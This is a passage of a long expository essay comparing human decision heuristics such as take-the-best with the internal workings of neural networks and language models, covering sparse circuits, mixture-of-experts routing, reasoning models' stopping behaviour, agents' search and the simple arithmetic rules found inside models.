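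Another circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It's smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, but it uses far more of the input. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over every token so far, and the model closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Any extra token lowers the average. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit can therefore depend on hundreds of tokens, but counting only its nodes would make it look more frugal than the circuit for quotation marks.

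Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. But the researchers chose simple, narrow tasks. For example, the quotation-mark circuit explains how the model picks between two kinds of mark, but not how it determines that the text should end there. The researchers also call freezing a unit at its average an imperfect test, because the circuit may still use that average. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

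A small circuit doesn't mean that the model uses little computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use, so Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the best models. In a preliminary experiment, they linked a sparse model to a dense one and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. These results suggest that the dense model holds similar information, but they don't show that its circuits are equally small.

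The weights outside a circuit still have uses. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one by one, far more than in a dense model. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A network with a hundred tiny circuits uses few weights for each answer but may need most of its weights across many answers.

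### Counting weights

An ordinary dense network uses nearly all its weights for every token, about 175 billion in GPT-3. Many recent models use a smaller share through a mixture-of-experts design, which divides some layers into many blocks called experts. A small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. Mistral AI reports that Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, uses 41 billion of its 675 billion weights per token, or about 6 per cent.

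That share looks frugal, but the number of weights used for a single token is still almost a quarter of GPT-3's. Gao and colleagues class such models as dense because almost all their weights are nonzero, even though the router leaves most of them idle at any one moment. Routers usually select the same number of experts for easy and hard tokens.

A network can leave weights idle and still use every cue, because each selected expert receives the full list of numbers that represents the token. If the San Diego hospital had twenty specialists and the receptionist sent each new patient to one of them, who took all 19 measurements, the hospital would use 5 per cent of its specialists but all the measurements. Breiman's decision tree instead reduces the number of measurements taken.

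### What one cue is

The number of cues a network uses also depends on the layer at which a researcher counts them, as with the feature for French text. In the bracket circuit, a single number represents the list's nesting depth and summarises every token in the text. In an image classifier, a late feature may summarise most of the picture.

If we count pixels instead of features because the network had to process every pixel to get the features, then human heuristics aren't frugal either. A doctor who asks whether a heartbeat is abnormally fast uses one cue, but her visual system has to turn the light from a monitor into a reading, and she has to remember what is normal. Someone who decides that Munich is larger than Augsburg because it has a better football team relies on a memory that took years to build and on a very large number of neurons to retrieve it. Psychologists leave this work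 out when they count cues. Gigerenzer and his colleagues do so openly, since they hold that simple rules work partly by exploiting capacities such as recognition memory.

A fair comparison has to count the same kinds of processing for the doctor and the network. If perception and memory count, neither is frugal. If they don't, the network's early layers shouldn't count either, and the question becomes how many late features determine an answer, which nobody can tell from the architecture. One good objection is that a doctor can skip the next measurement, while a standard network computes its late features whether or not the answer depends on them.

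Compound cues raise the same problem within psychology. Standard take-the-best can't use cues that matter only in combination, so psychologists have proposed a variant that treats such a combination as a single cue. They tested it in three experiments. In two of them, a combination of cues (both present, or at least one present) was highly valid. When the instructions suggested that the two cues worked through the same cause, the variant gave the best account of most participants' choices. Otherwise ordinary take-the-best did. What people treated as one cue therefore depended on their beliefs about causes.

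A person who checks for fever and rash together could be counted as using two cues, because she has to look up both, or one, because her decision depends only on whether both are present. The same ambiguity arises in networks, which constantly form combinations such as "not" with "good". But if every combination counted as one cue, so would a weighted total of cues, which is why Shah and Oppenheimer rule out a "utility heuristic".

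So there has to be some limit on which combinations count. For people, psychologists can use the causes those people believe in. For networks, the dictionary sets the limit, and different dictionaries set different limits. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a general feature for saying "during" should be. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specialised as the dictionary grew. The researchers often group related features by hand and treat each group as one node, which makes the graphs easier to read but means the count of features depends on their judgment.

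A feature count depends on the dictionary used to identify the features as well as on the network, so a single figure, such as 55 nodes for an acronym, is weak evidence about frugality. Comparing counts within one dictionary is safer. With the same dictionary and pruning rule, researchers could check whether a model uses fewer features to answer one question than another. They could then make the weaker features favor a different answer from the strongest one, rather than only deleting them, to test whether the strongest still determines the answer.

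## Search, stopping and parallel processing

Take-the-best uses few cues because a person following it stops looking as soon as one cue decides. Even when a few words or features are enough for a network's answer, the network has usually processed all the others. *The Robustness of the Take The Best Configural Heuristic* (Hoffrage, Garcia-Retamero and Czienskowski, 2005) breaks heuristics like take-the-best down into a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. The difference described here is in the stopping rule.

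### What a forward pass lacks

A language model has a decision rule if one includes the program that picks each token. It has no search rule, because it takes in the whole text at once. (Search here means looking up information about the options, which is different from a chess program's search through possible moves.)

A standard network has no stopping rule either. GPT-3 runs all 96 layers for every token it produces, so the amount of computation depends on the length of the text and not on its difficulty. Completing "The capital of France is" takes as much arithmetic as completing an equally long fragment of an unsolved mathematical problem. Someone who follows take-the-best, by contrast, might look up one cue for an easy pair of cities and six for a hard one.

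### Networks that vary their depth

Early-exit networks can stop before the last layer. They have extra outputs partway through, and a program returns the first answer whose confidence reaches a set threshold. Suppose an image classifier has 12 layers, extra outputs after layers 4 and 8, and a threshold of 95 per cent. If a clear photo of a dog gets 98 per cent for "dog" at layer 4, the program returns that answer and skips the other eight layers. A blurred photo that gets 60 per cent at layer 4 and 80 per cent at layer 8 goes through all 12.

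Adaptive-depth networks learn how much computation to use on each input. In one design, the network produces a stopping score between 0 and 1 after each round of processing, and processing stops when the scores add up to about 1. Training penalises every extra round, so the network tends to use more rounds only where they improve its answers.

These networks have a stopping rule but still no search rule. The classifier's first layer processes every pixel of the clear photo, so exiting early reduces the number of layers used but not the number of cues. The stopping rule is also only as reliable as the confidence estimate it uses. In Feng and colleagues' reading test, the network's confidence rose when they cut a question down to the word "did", so it would have been a poor guide to when to stop.

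### When reasoning models stop

A reasoning model writes out a line of thought before it answers. Each token requires a full forward pass, but the number of tokens varies from question to question. The model ends its reasoning by producing a special token, which it predicts like any other, so training shapes the stopping rule along with the rest of the policy.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured how well six open models stop reasoning. They generated 16 lines of reasoning per question, cut each one at intervals of roughly 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers from each truncated version. They defined the peak as the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers. On average, the models wrote 64.3 per cent of their reasoning after the peak and were 9.03 percentage points less accurate at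 the end than at the peak.

| Test | Reasoning written after the peak | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

On MATH, the models wrote the most unnecessary reasoning, but it did the least harm because later steps mostly left the answers unchanged. The right place to stop also varied when the same model answered the same question again. Two attempts differed by an average of 20 percentage points in the share of reasoning written after the peak.

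Some of the lost accuracy may be due to chance, because Guan and colleagues chose the peak after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly at each of 32 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best of the 32 will score about 75 per cent on average by luck, and the model will seem to lose 25 points by the end. This effect is largest on questions where the model is unsure, and disappears where it is always right or always wrong. The models are also small, and all date from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B wrote 41 per cent of its reasoning after the peak, compared with 65 to 74 per cent for the other five, so stopping seems to depend a good deal on how developers train a model.

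Models also tend to stop late in other measurements. In *DyCon* (2026), the right answer typically first appeared 33 per cent of the way through the reasoning for QwQ-32B and 43 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmless extra reasoning from reasoning that makes a model abandon a right answer. They tested mainly models that reason about images, and interrupted them after every step with the line "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average.

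Nobody could use this as a stopping rule, as Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options, independently at ten points, would hit the right one at least once 94 per cent of the time. The researchers reply that models abandoned right answers more often on open-ended questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 per cent), although lucky guesses are less likely without options to choose from. This is a good argument against blind guessing, but a model could still waver between two plausible answers.

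Models can also give up too early on a promising approach. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study of this "underthinking" by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the psychologists). On hard tests, models used 225 per cent more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched between lines of thought 418 per cent more often. So a model can stop too early on each idea and too late overall. The figures don't show that switching causes mistakes, since hard questions probably lead to more of both. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that models also reason at length about simple problems and too little about complex ones.

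Engineers can impose a stopping rule from outside by deciding beforehand whether a question needs any reasoning, setting a maximum number of tokens for it, or interrupting the reasoning when some signal suggests it has gone far enough. Guan and colleagues calculated how well each approach could do if someone knew the accuracy at every possible stopping point. Interrupting did best and the yes/no decision worst. This ranking follows from the definitions, because each more flexible approach allows all the choices of the simpler ones and others. In practice it is hard to know when to interrupt. Caldarella and colleagues found that early-stopping methods cut harmless extra reasoning by up to half but did not prevent models from abandoning right answers.

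Someone who follows take-the-best cannot abandon a right answer in this way, because she never looks at the cues that might change her mind.

### Agents that choose what to look up

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take one action after another, such as searching the web or opening a file. Suppose a company asks an agent which of two suppliers is more reliable. The agent might open the delivery records, find that supplier A is late three times as often as B, and answer that B is more reliable. Or it might also read customer reviews and the suppliers' accounts before answering. The agent therefore has something like a search rule and a stopping rule, although both are learned and can vary from one run to the next.

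The agent is frugal in that it leaves some documents unopened, but its decision rule is still that of a language model. Every word of the documents it opens becomes part of the text the network processes in the next forward pass, so the reviews and accounts together can outweigh the delivery records.

Researchers can study an agent's search much as psychologists study people's. In Mouselab, participants see a table of hidden values and click on a cell to reveal it, leaving a record of what they looked up and in what order. An agent's log contains the same information. It would show whether the agent starts with the most valid source and whether it stops at the first one that distinguishes the suppliers. The findings on overthinking may not carry over to agents, since they come from models reasoning about a fixed question, while each look-up takes an agent extra time.

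### The argument from the serial bottleneck

Psychologists have usually explained frugality as a way to save effort. In 1988, John Payne and colleagues measured mental effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. With two options and four cues, take-the-best may need only three steps, two to read the values of the first cue and one to compare them. The weighted-additive rule needs 23 steps (eight readings, eight multiplications, six additions and a comparison), not counting recall of the weights.

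Stukelj (2020), in *On the simplicity of simple heuristics*, objects that this picture is a legacy of early AI research, which treated thinking as one operation after another. If the mind works that way, every extra cue delays a decision, and ignoring cues speeds it up. Modern neuroscience doesn't support the assumption that serial processing is the bottleneck. Neurons receive many signals at once, and so do the units of an artificial network, which can carry out all eight multiplications at the same time. Such a system gains much less from skipping a cue.

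The argument has limits even for artificial networks. Doing a thousand multiplications in parallel saves time, but it takes roughly as much energy as doing them in sequence, so a network that skipped most of them would still use less energy. Search outside the network also remains serial. A doctor has to take each measurement before anyone can process it, and an agent has to wait for each document to load.

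Collins, in *The power of heuristics*, quotes a defence of simple heuristics that accepts part of the objection by limiting the claim of greater speed to cases where a person has to search for information outside her head. The main argument is that a rule with few adjustable numbers is less likely to fit accidents in the data it was learned from, so it may predict new cases better. That advantage doesn't depend on processing speed, so a parallel system could also benefit from ignoring cues.

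### How quickly people can weigh all the cues

People can sometimes weigh several cues quickly. In 2008, Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch showed participants all the information about two options at once. Most participants made choices that matched the weighted-additive rule, and did so in about 1.5 seconds. That speed is hard to explain if they were multiplying and adding one step at a time.

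Glöckner and Betsch proposed instead that much of the weighing is automatic and happens in parallel. Their parallel constraint satisfaction model is a small network with a node for each cue and each option. More valid cues receive more activation. Cues pass activation to the options they favour and reduce the activation of those they don't. Activation also flows back, so an option that gets ahead strengthens the cues in its favour and weakens the others. A program updates the activations repeatedly until they settle. The option with the higher activation is the predicted choice, the number of updates predicts the decision time, and the gap between the options predicts confidence. The network settles sooner when the cues agree, so the model can explain why an extra cue sometimes speeds people up.

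Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, tested the model on 128 people who chose between two stocks. Participants saw the forecasts of four experts and how often each expert had been right. The researchers told one group to decide spontaneously and the other to take their time. The first group took 5.6 seconds per decision on average and the second took 9.2, but the mix of strategies didn't differ significantly between the groups. Overall, the network model best described 59 per cent of participants, the weighted-additive rule 28 per cent, and take-the-best or tallying 13 per cent.

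These classifications depend heavily on decision times and confidence, because the models predict nearly the same choices. Take-the-best matched 87 per cent of choices and the fitted network matched 93 per cent. The network's predicted times correlated with each person's actual times at only 0.25 on average.

A good fit to the network model also doesn't show that someone trades cues off much. The model subtracts 0.5, the success rate of guessing, from each validity and raises the result to a power that can vary between people. With a power of 2, validities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.55 give inputs of about 0.09, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.003, so the first is larger than the other three together. The average fitted power was 1.7 in the spontaneous group and 2.0 in the other. Some participants may therefore have processed all the cues in parallel and still chosen much as take-the-best would.

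Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) give stronger evidence of trade-offs in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*. They asked 54 people to choose between job candidates scored from 1 to 9 on three to five attributes, and told them how much weight each attribute carried. Participants typically took 1.5 seconds to choose and picked the candidate with the higher weighted total 84 per cent of the time. When take-the-best favoured the other candidate, 63 to 69 per cent of participants mostly chose by the weighted total.

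Atun and colleagues also checked whether these people might have been using a single attribute, picked at random each time, which can produce the same pattern of choices. They compared decision times on pairs like these, with weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| Pair | Scores of A | Scores of B | Weighted totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 2, 2 | 2, 8, 6 | 30 and 28 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 4, 6, 2 | 28 and 26 |

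A leads by two points in both pairs, so someone who weighs all the attributes should find them equally hard. Someone who picks one attribute should usually be faster on pair 1, where every attribute shows a big difference. Across the experiment, big differences on the attributes did not make people faster when the totals were equally close, so most participants who seemed to weigh the attributes probably did.

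About a third of the participants mostly chose as take-the-best would, and in a second experiment with 63 people about half did. These people were not significantly faster than the others in the first experiment. They took longer and felt less confident when the less important attributes favored the other option, so they must have registered these attributes even though the attributes didn't decide their choices. Like a network with steep weights, they made noncompensatory choices without being frugal.

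### Choosing a strategy to suit the task

Others hold that people have several strategies and select one to suit the task. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Simple Heuristics* compares such a person to a mechanic with a toolbox. A person might use take-the-best when one cue is much better than the rest, and weigh the cues when they are about equally good. Rieskamp and Otto's bank consultants fit this view, since their choices shifted with the feedback. So does an experiment by Olschewski and Rieskamp, described in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, in which people choosing between gambles followed more noncompensatory strategies under time pressure.

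The two sides have often studied different tasks. Payne's participants, who also turned to simpler strategies under time pressure, had to click to reveal each value, which makes search slow and serial, while Glöckner and Betsch's participants saw everything at once. Results also depend on what participants learn. In a 2007 study by Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky, people learned from feedback which features of insects indicated poison, and most came to rely on a single feature. Atun and colleagues point out that take-the-best and weighing had always agreed during training, so participants had no reason to learn more than one feature. People probably adapt, but a change in their choices could come from a new strategy or from new weights in the same parallel process.

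People deliberately following a heuristic can also take longer when it uses less information. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, trained 206 people to use either take-the-best or tallying to compare two countries on seven economic statistics. Ticks and crosses showed which country did better on each statistic, and the order of the statistics changed every time. Take-the-best needed at most three statistics and tallying needed all seven, yet the people using take-the-best were slower. With a two-second limit, they often failed to follow their rule, while the people using tallying did about as well as before.

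People could take in a set of ticks and crosses almost at a glance, but to use take-the-best they had to find the most important statistic in a shuffled list. If anything, the figures understate the difficulty, because the researchers excluded 26 per cent of the take-the-best group, mostly for failing to master the rule in practice, and only 1 per cent of the other group. Take-the-best became the faster rule in a second experiment, where the best cue was easy to find and the cues were hard to add up, so the speed of a frugal rule depends on how the information is laid out.

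### One procedure with an adjustable threshold

Some psychologists think that take-the-best and full weighing are the same procedure with different settings. *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (Lee and Cummins, 2004) proposes a model in which a person looks up cues in order of validity, keeps a running total of the evidence, and stops when one option's lead reaches a threshold. If no lead has reached the threshold after the last cue, the person chooses the option that is ahead.

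The model measures evidence in log-odds. A cue with validity v adds ln(v / (1 − v)) to the option it favours, so a more valid cue adds more evidence and a cue that is right half the time adds none. Suppose four cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the first favours A while the others favour B.

| Cue | Favours | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.20 | A ahead by 2.20 |
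| 2 | B | 1.39 | A ahead by 0.81 |
| 3 | B | 0.85 | B ahead by 0.04 |
| 4 | B | 0.41 | B ahead by 0.44 |

With a threshold of 2, she stops after the first cue and chooses A, as take-the-best would. With a threshold of 3, she looks up all four cues and chooses B. A threshold below 0.4 always gives take-the-best, because any cue that differs between the options is then enough to stop the search. With a threshold above 4.84, the total of all four, she always looks up everything. With a threshold in between, she sometimes stops early.

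Lee and Cummins' participants were each consistent but differed from one another, and the model accounted for 84.5 per cent of their decisions. *Adjusting the Spanner* (Newell, Collins and Lee, 2007) compares the threshold to the width of an adjustable spanner's jaws, because a person with such a spanner doesn't have to choose among the tools in a toolbox. Newell and his colleagues taught 47 students to recognise members of a fictional secret society by their clothes, then tested them on pairs where take-the-best and full weighing disagreed.

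Twelve students consistently followed take-the-best, eight consistently weighed everything, nine switched between the two when the clothes appeared as pictures instead of text, and 18 were inconsistent. A version of the threshold model that allowed for individual differences and switching explained 87 per cent of decisions, compared with 53 per cent for take-the-best alone. This version had an advantage because the researchers grouped students by their majority choices in each format before fitting it, although their criterion for comparing models did penalise the extra flexibility. *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making* (2008) suggests that people's thresholds differ because some want to be more confident than others before they decide.

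Atun and colleagues tested two predictions of the threshold model. The first was that people whose choices match take-the-best would decide faster than people who weigh all the cues, because they stop sooner. The study found no such difference. The second was that when the two rules disagree, choices that fit take-the-best would be faster. This held only for participants in the first experiment who mostly followed take-the-best. The researchers conclude that some people may look up cues in sequence until they reach a threshold, but that those who weigh all the cues probably process them in parallel.

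Engineers could give an agent a threshold of this kind. The agent would open documents in order of reliability, keep a running total of the evidence, and stop when one supplier was far enough ahead. At a low threshold it would decide by the first document that distinguished the suppliers, and at a high one it would read them all. An early-exit network combines the cues in its first layers, so lowering its threshold would not turn it into take-the-best. The network would answer after less processing, but three weak cues could still outweigh a strong one.

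## Simple rules found inside networks

A network that processes its whole input in parallel could still consist of many small rules, each using little information. Researchers who have looked inside language models report finding such rules, and some describe a model as a "bag of heuristics". The most detailed evidence comes from arithmetic, where it's easy to check which patterns in the numbers each part of a model responds to.

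### Rules for small sums

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. It represents every whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce "158" in one forward pass rather than one digit at a time.

To find which parts of the model matter for computing 226 − 68, the researchers first ran it on a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and stored the output of every part. They then ran it on 226 − 68, replaced one part's output with the stored one, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A large shift meant the part was important.

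In the resulting circuit, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the end of the prompt, where the later layers of units, usually called neurons, produce the answer. With every other part of the model frozen at its average output, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the full model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough.

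The neurons followed rules of five kinds:

- Ranges: the result lies between 150 and 180.
- Remainders: the second number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.
- Digit patterns: the result has a 6 in the tens place.
- Equal numbers: the two numbers are the same, which in subtraction favours the answer 0.
- Sets of results: in division, a neuron may favour a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

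A program assigned 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one rule. It compared the sums that activated a neuron most with the sums that fitted the rule, and accepted a match if 60 per cent of them overlapped. That threshold is low for broad rules, because half of all sums have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would reach about 50 per cent.

Switching neurons off is a better test. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other sums fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published snapshots from its training, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the rules that fitted a sum brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training that the researchers examined.

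Models also seem to use the same neurons when a calculation is presented in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as plain arithmetic, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that all three formats shared. Where a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because these neurons help write the answer to the output, so copying their activity may simply copy the answer.

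### One addition, step by step

Suppose that Llama3-8B has to complete "187 + 67 =". Nikankin and colleagues publish a few of its addition neurons, and four of them show how the rules could combine here:

1. A neuron in layer 16 responds to small numbers, roughly those up to 100, and 67 fits. It favours no sensible answer itself, but later layers can use its output.
2. A neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Both 187 and 67 do.
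3. A neuron in the last layer responds to results around 250, and increases the logits of 250 to 259.
4. Another neuron in the last layer responds to results with a 6 in the tens place. It should contribute little here.

A neuron can respond to "results around 250" before the model has computed the answer. If its inputs include the rough sizes of the two numbers, it can add them and respond only when the total is near 250.

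None of these rules picks out 254 on its own, but several together can. In the table below, each row is a rule and each number is what it adds to the logit of a candidate answer. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | 254 | 259 | 244 | 253 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 240 and 270 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Remainder of 4 when divided by 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
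| Result is even | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

If these were the only candidates, the softmax would give 254 a probability of 46 per cent. With three times as many neurons of each kind, the totals would triple and the probability would rise to 81 per cent. The model therefore doesn't need a separate neuron for each answer, or any single neuron that identifies the answer with certainty.

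This account explains the model's successes better than its mistakes. On average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, whereas Nikankin and colleagues had expected fewer. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower for the sums it got wrong.

### A board game and a word game

Othello-GPT is a small language model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained lists of random legal moves and no picture of the board. Researchers could still read from its internal activity whether each square was empty or which player held it. In 2024, another group tried to find out how the model computes this.

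They found many rules that each covered a small part of the board. According to one, if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the pieces on B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. Later layers correct this rule when it is wrong. They also found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detected sets of board patterns, each set making a particular move legal.

The group presented this as an interim report and could not rule out that the model also contains a compact algorithm. Switching off one of the pattern neurons in the middle layers reduced the probability of its move by only about 1.5 points on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by about 15 points, so those neurons seem to suppress moves.

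The model may also be a poor guide to other networks. With 25 million weights, it had plenty of room to memorise rules for a fairly simple game. And a transformer can't easily update a board after each move, as a person would. It finishes computing the board in its later layers, so the early layers can't use that result when they process the next move. Local rules may therefore have been the easiest solution.

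*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tries to predict language models' outputs from three simple statistics: how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the words before it. After "the cat sat on the", for example, "mat" scores high on the second because many texts contain that phrase. The paper fits a weighted sum of the three to the probabilities that models gave to words in ordinary sentences, at many points in training, for models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights.

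Early in training, the sum explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in these probabilities (on a logarithmic scale), depending on the model. The fit then worsened, most of all for the largest models, but after the earliest steps the sum always explained at least half of the variation. The 98 per cent figure therefore applies to models that have learned little beyond which words are common. The largest models' predictions moved away from the three statistics when these models began to beat smaller ones on standard tests, so their extra ability probably depends on something more complex.

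The word statistics are also simple in only one sense. Predicting a word from the previous four ignores the rest of the text but requires a table of how often millions of phrases occur. As Hoffman warned about clinicians, a formula that fits a network's outputs need not describe the process that produced them.

### Addition by turning dials

Other researchers think that language models add with a single coordinated method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined how three models, including Pythia-6.9B and the older open model GPT-J, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several dials. The main dials had 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. For example, 37 and 47 are both at 7 on the dial with 10 marks, but at different places on the dial with 100.

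To add 37 and 45, the model would turn each dial by both amounts. The ten-mark dial would go from 7, past the top, to 2, and the hundred-mark dial would reach 82. Neither dial is reliable alone, because 82 and 83 are so close on the hundred-mark dial that a little noise could confuse them. The ten-mark dial separates them clearly but shows 72 and 82 at the same mark.

Suppose the model scores how close each candidate is to the dial's position by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match.

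| Candidate | Hundred-mark dial | Ten-mark dial | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 83 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 72 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in small networks trained on clock arithmetic. A single dial gives high scores to the right answer's neighbours as well as to the right answer, but several dials together identify the right answer.

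Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their account by replacing a model's internal activity for a number with a reconstruction from nine quantities: the number's size and two coordinates for each of four dials. In GPT-J, the reconstruction raised the right answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original activity. It did worse on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the model may represent numbers in other ways too. The researchers also could not isolate the step that combines the two positions into one, and they say the dials may be one of several methods.

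Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found more evidence of a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then turns 14 into February. When the researchers moved the relevant internal activity from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. It adds the same way for weekdays and hours, using 28 neurons (about 0.2 per cent of one layer) that fall into groups by dial. Separate rules for months, weekdays and numbers would not need to share neurons.

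The two accounts are more similar than they look. A neuron that responds to numbers with a remainder of 2 after division by 5 can be described as following a rule about remainders or as reading a dial with five marks. The method in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* also adds up scores from several imprecise sources. Imprecise rules can together give an exact method. If one rule says that the result is between 250 and 259 and another that it ends in 4, the answer must be 254. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in a language model, with one pathway for the rough size and another for the last digit.

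Researchers mainly disagree about whether the rules form a system that covers every case. They could test this with numbers that a model has never seen in sums, where a general method should work and isolated rules should fail. That is hard with Llama's single-token numbers because there are only a thousand of them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

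### Evidence from larger models

Nikankin and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama3-70B, which has about nine times as many weights as Llama3-8B, and got similar results. Outside researchers can usually study only the answers of the largest commercial models. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula for how accuracy in addition changes with the length of the numbers. The formula fitted Google's Gemini Flash and a DeepSeek model but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt forced the models to add digit by digit in a fixed way, the formula fitted all three.

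The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may use different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, neither a single bag of rules nor a single set of dials would describe it. But this is a guess based on error rates, and other explanations are possible.

Errors on long sums can also look like slips in a written procedure. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises an account by Wen and colleagues in which errors in sums with around ten digits tend to be off by one, because noise pushes the internal signal for a carry across the boundary between two digits. A model that makes this kind of mistake must be tracking carries in some form, which rules about ranges and remainders don't require.

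### The Heuristics Hypothesis

In 2024, a writer on the forum LessWrong generalized these findings into the "Heuristics Hypothesis". On this view, everything a neural network computes breaks down into simple local functions learned from the training data, with later layers using the results of earlier ones. The proposal is mainly meant to guide research. If it is right, researchers should look for individual rules and how they combine, and people should be able to understand what they find.

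Critics replied that no finding about a network could contradict the hypothesis, because any computation can be broken down into simple functions if the number of rules is unlimited. The author accepted this for some versions of the hypothesis but replied that the claim about human understanding could still turn out false. That claim doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis, though. People can understand a single logic gate, which combines two yes/no signals into one, without being able to understand a computer by looking at its billions of gates.

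An argument about simple ciphers shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. GPT-4 was unusually good at decoding texts in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, by far the most common shift online. That suggests a memorised rule. It was also better at short shifts than at long ones, which one critic took as evidence of step-by-step reasoning. A defender of the hypothesis replied that the model might have a rule for moving a letter forward one place and a limited ability to repeat it, which is also a heuristic explanation.

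The critic proposed adding limits to the hypothesis, such as claiming that each rule depends on fewer than five earlier ones, or that a rule serves fewer than five purposes across all texts. Researchers could then refute the claim by finding a network that breaks the limit. The findings about arithmetic are more informative than the general hypothesis because they can also be refuted. They identify which neurons follow which rules, so researchers can predict which sums the network will do worse on when those neurons are switched off.

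### Do the whole network's properties match its parts'?

The layer-17 neuron that responds to remainders of 2 ignores the size of a number, much as a person who checks a single cue ignores the others. Other neurons respond to size, so the model as a whole doesn't ignore it. A network ignores only the information that all its parts ignore. To add correctly, it can't ignore any digit, since changing one digit of either number changes the answer.

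A set of rules can also be reliable when its individual rules are not. The rule "the result is between 250 and 259" can't identify an answer by itself, but it can be part of a set of rules that always does. Simple parts can also form a whole that nobody can follow, as with the logic gates. Even a single neuron that responds to something simple may do a lot of arithmetic. To detect a remainder of 2, a neuron in Llama3-8B multiplies 4,096 inputs by weights and adds the results.

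A model made up of these rules does share one property with them. Training produced both, so the alignment writers' sense of "heuristic" fits the model as well as the rules.

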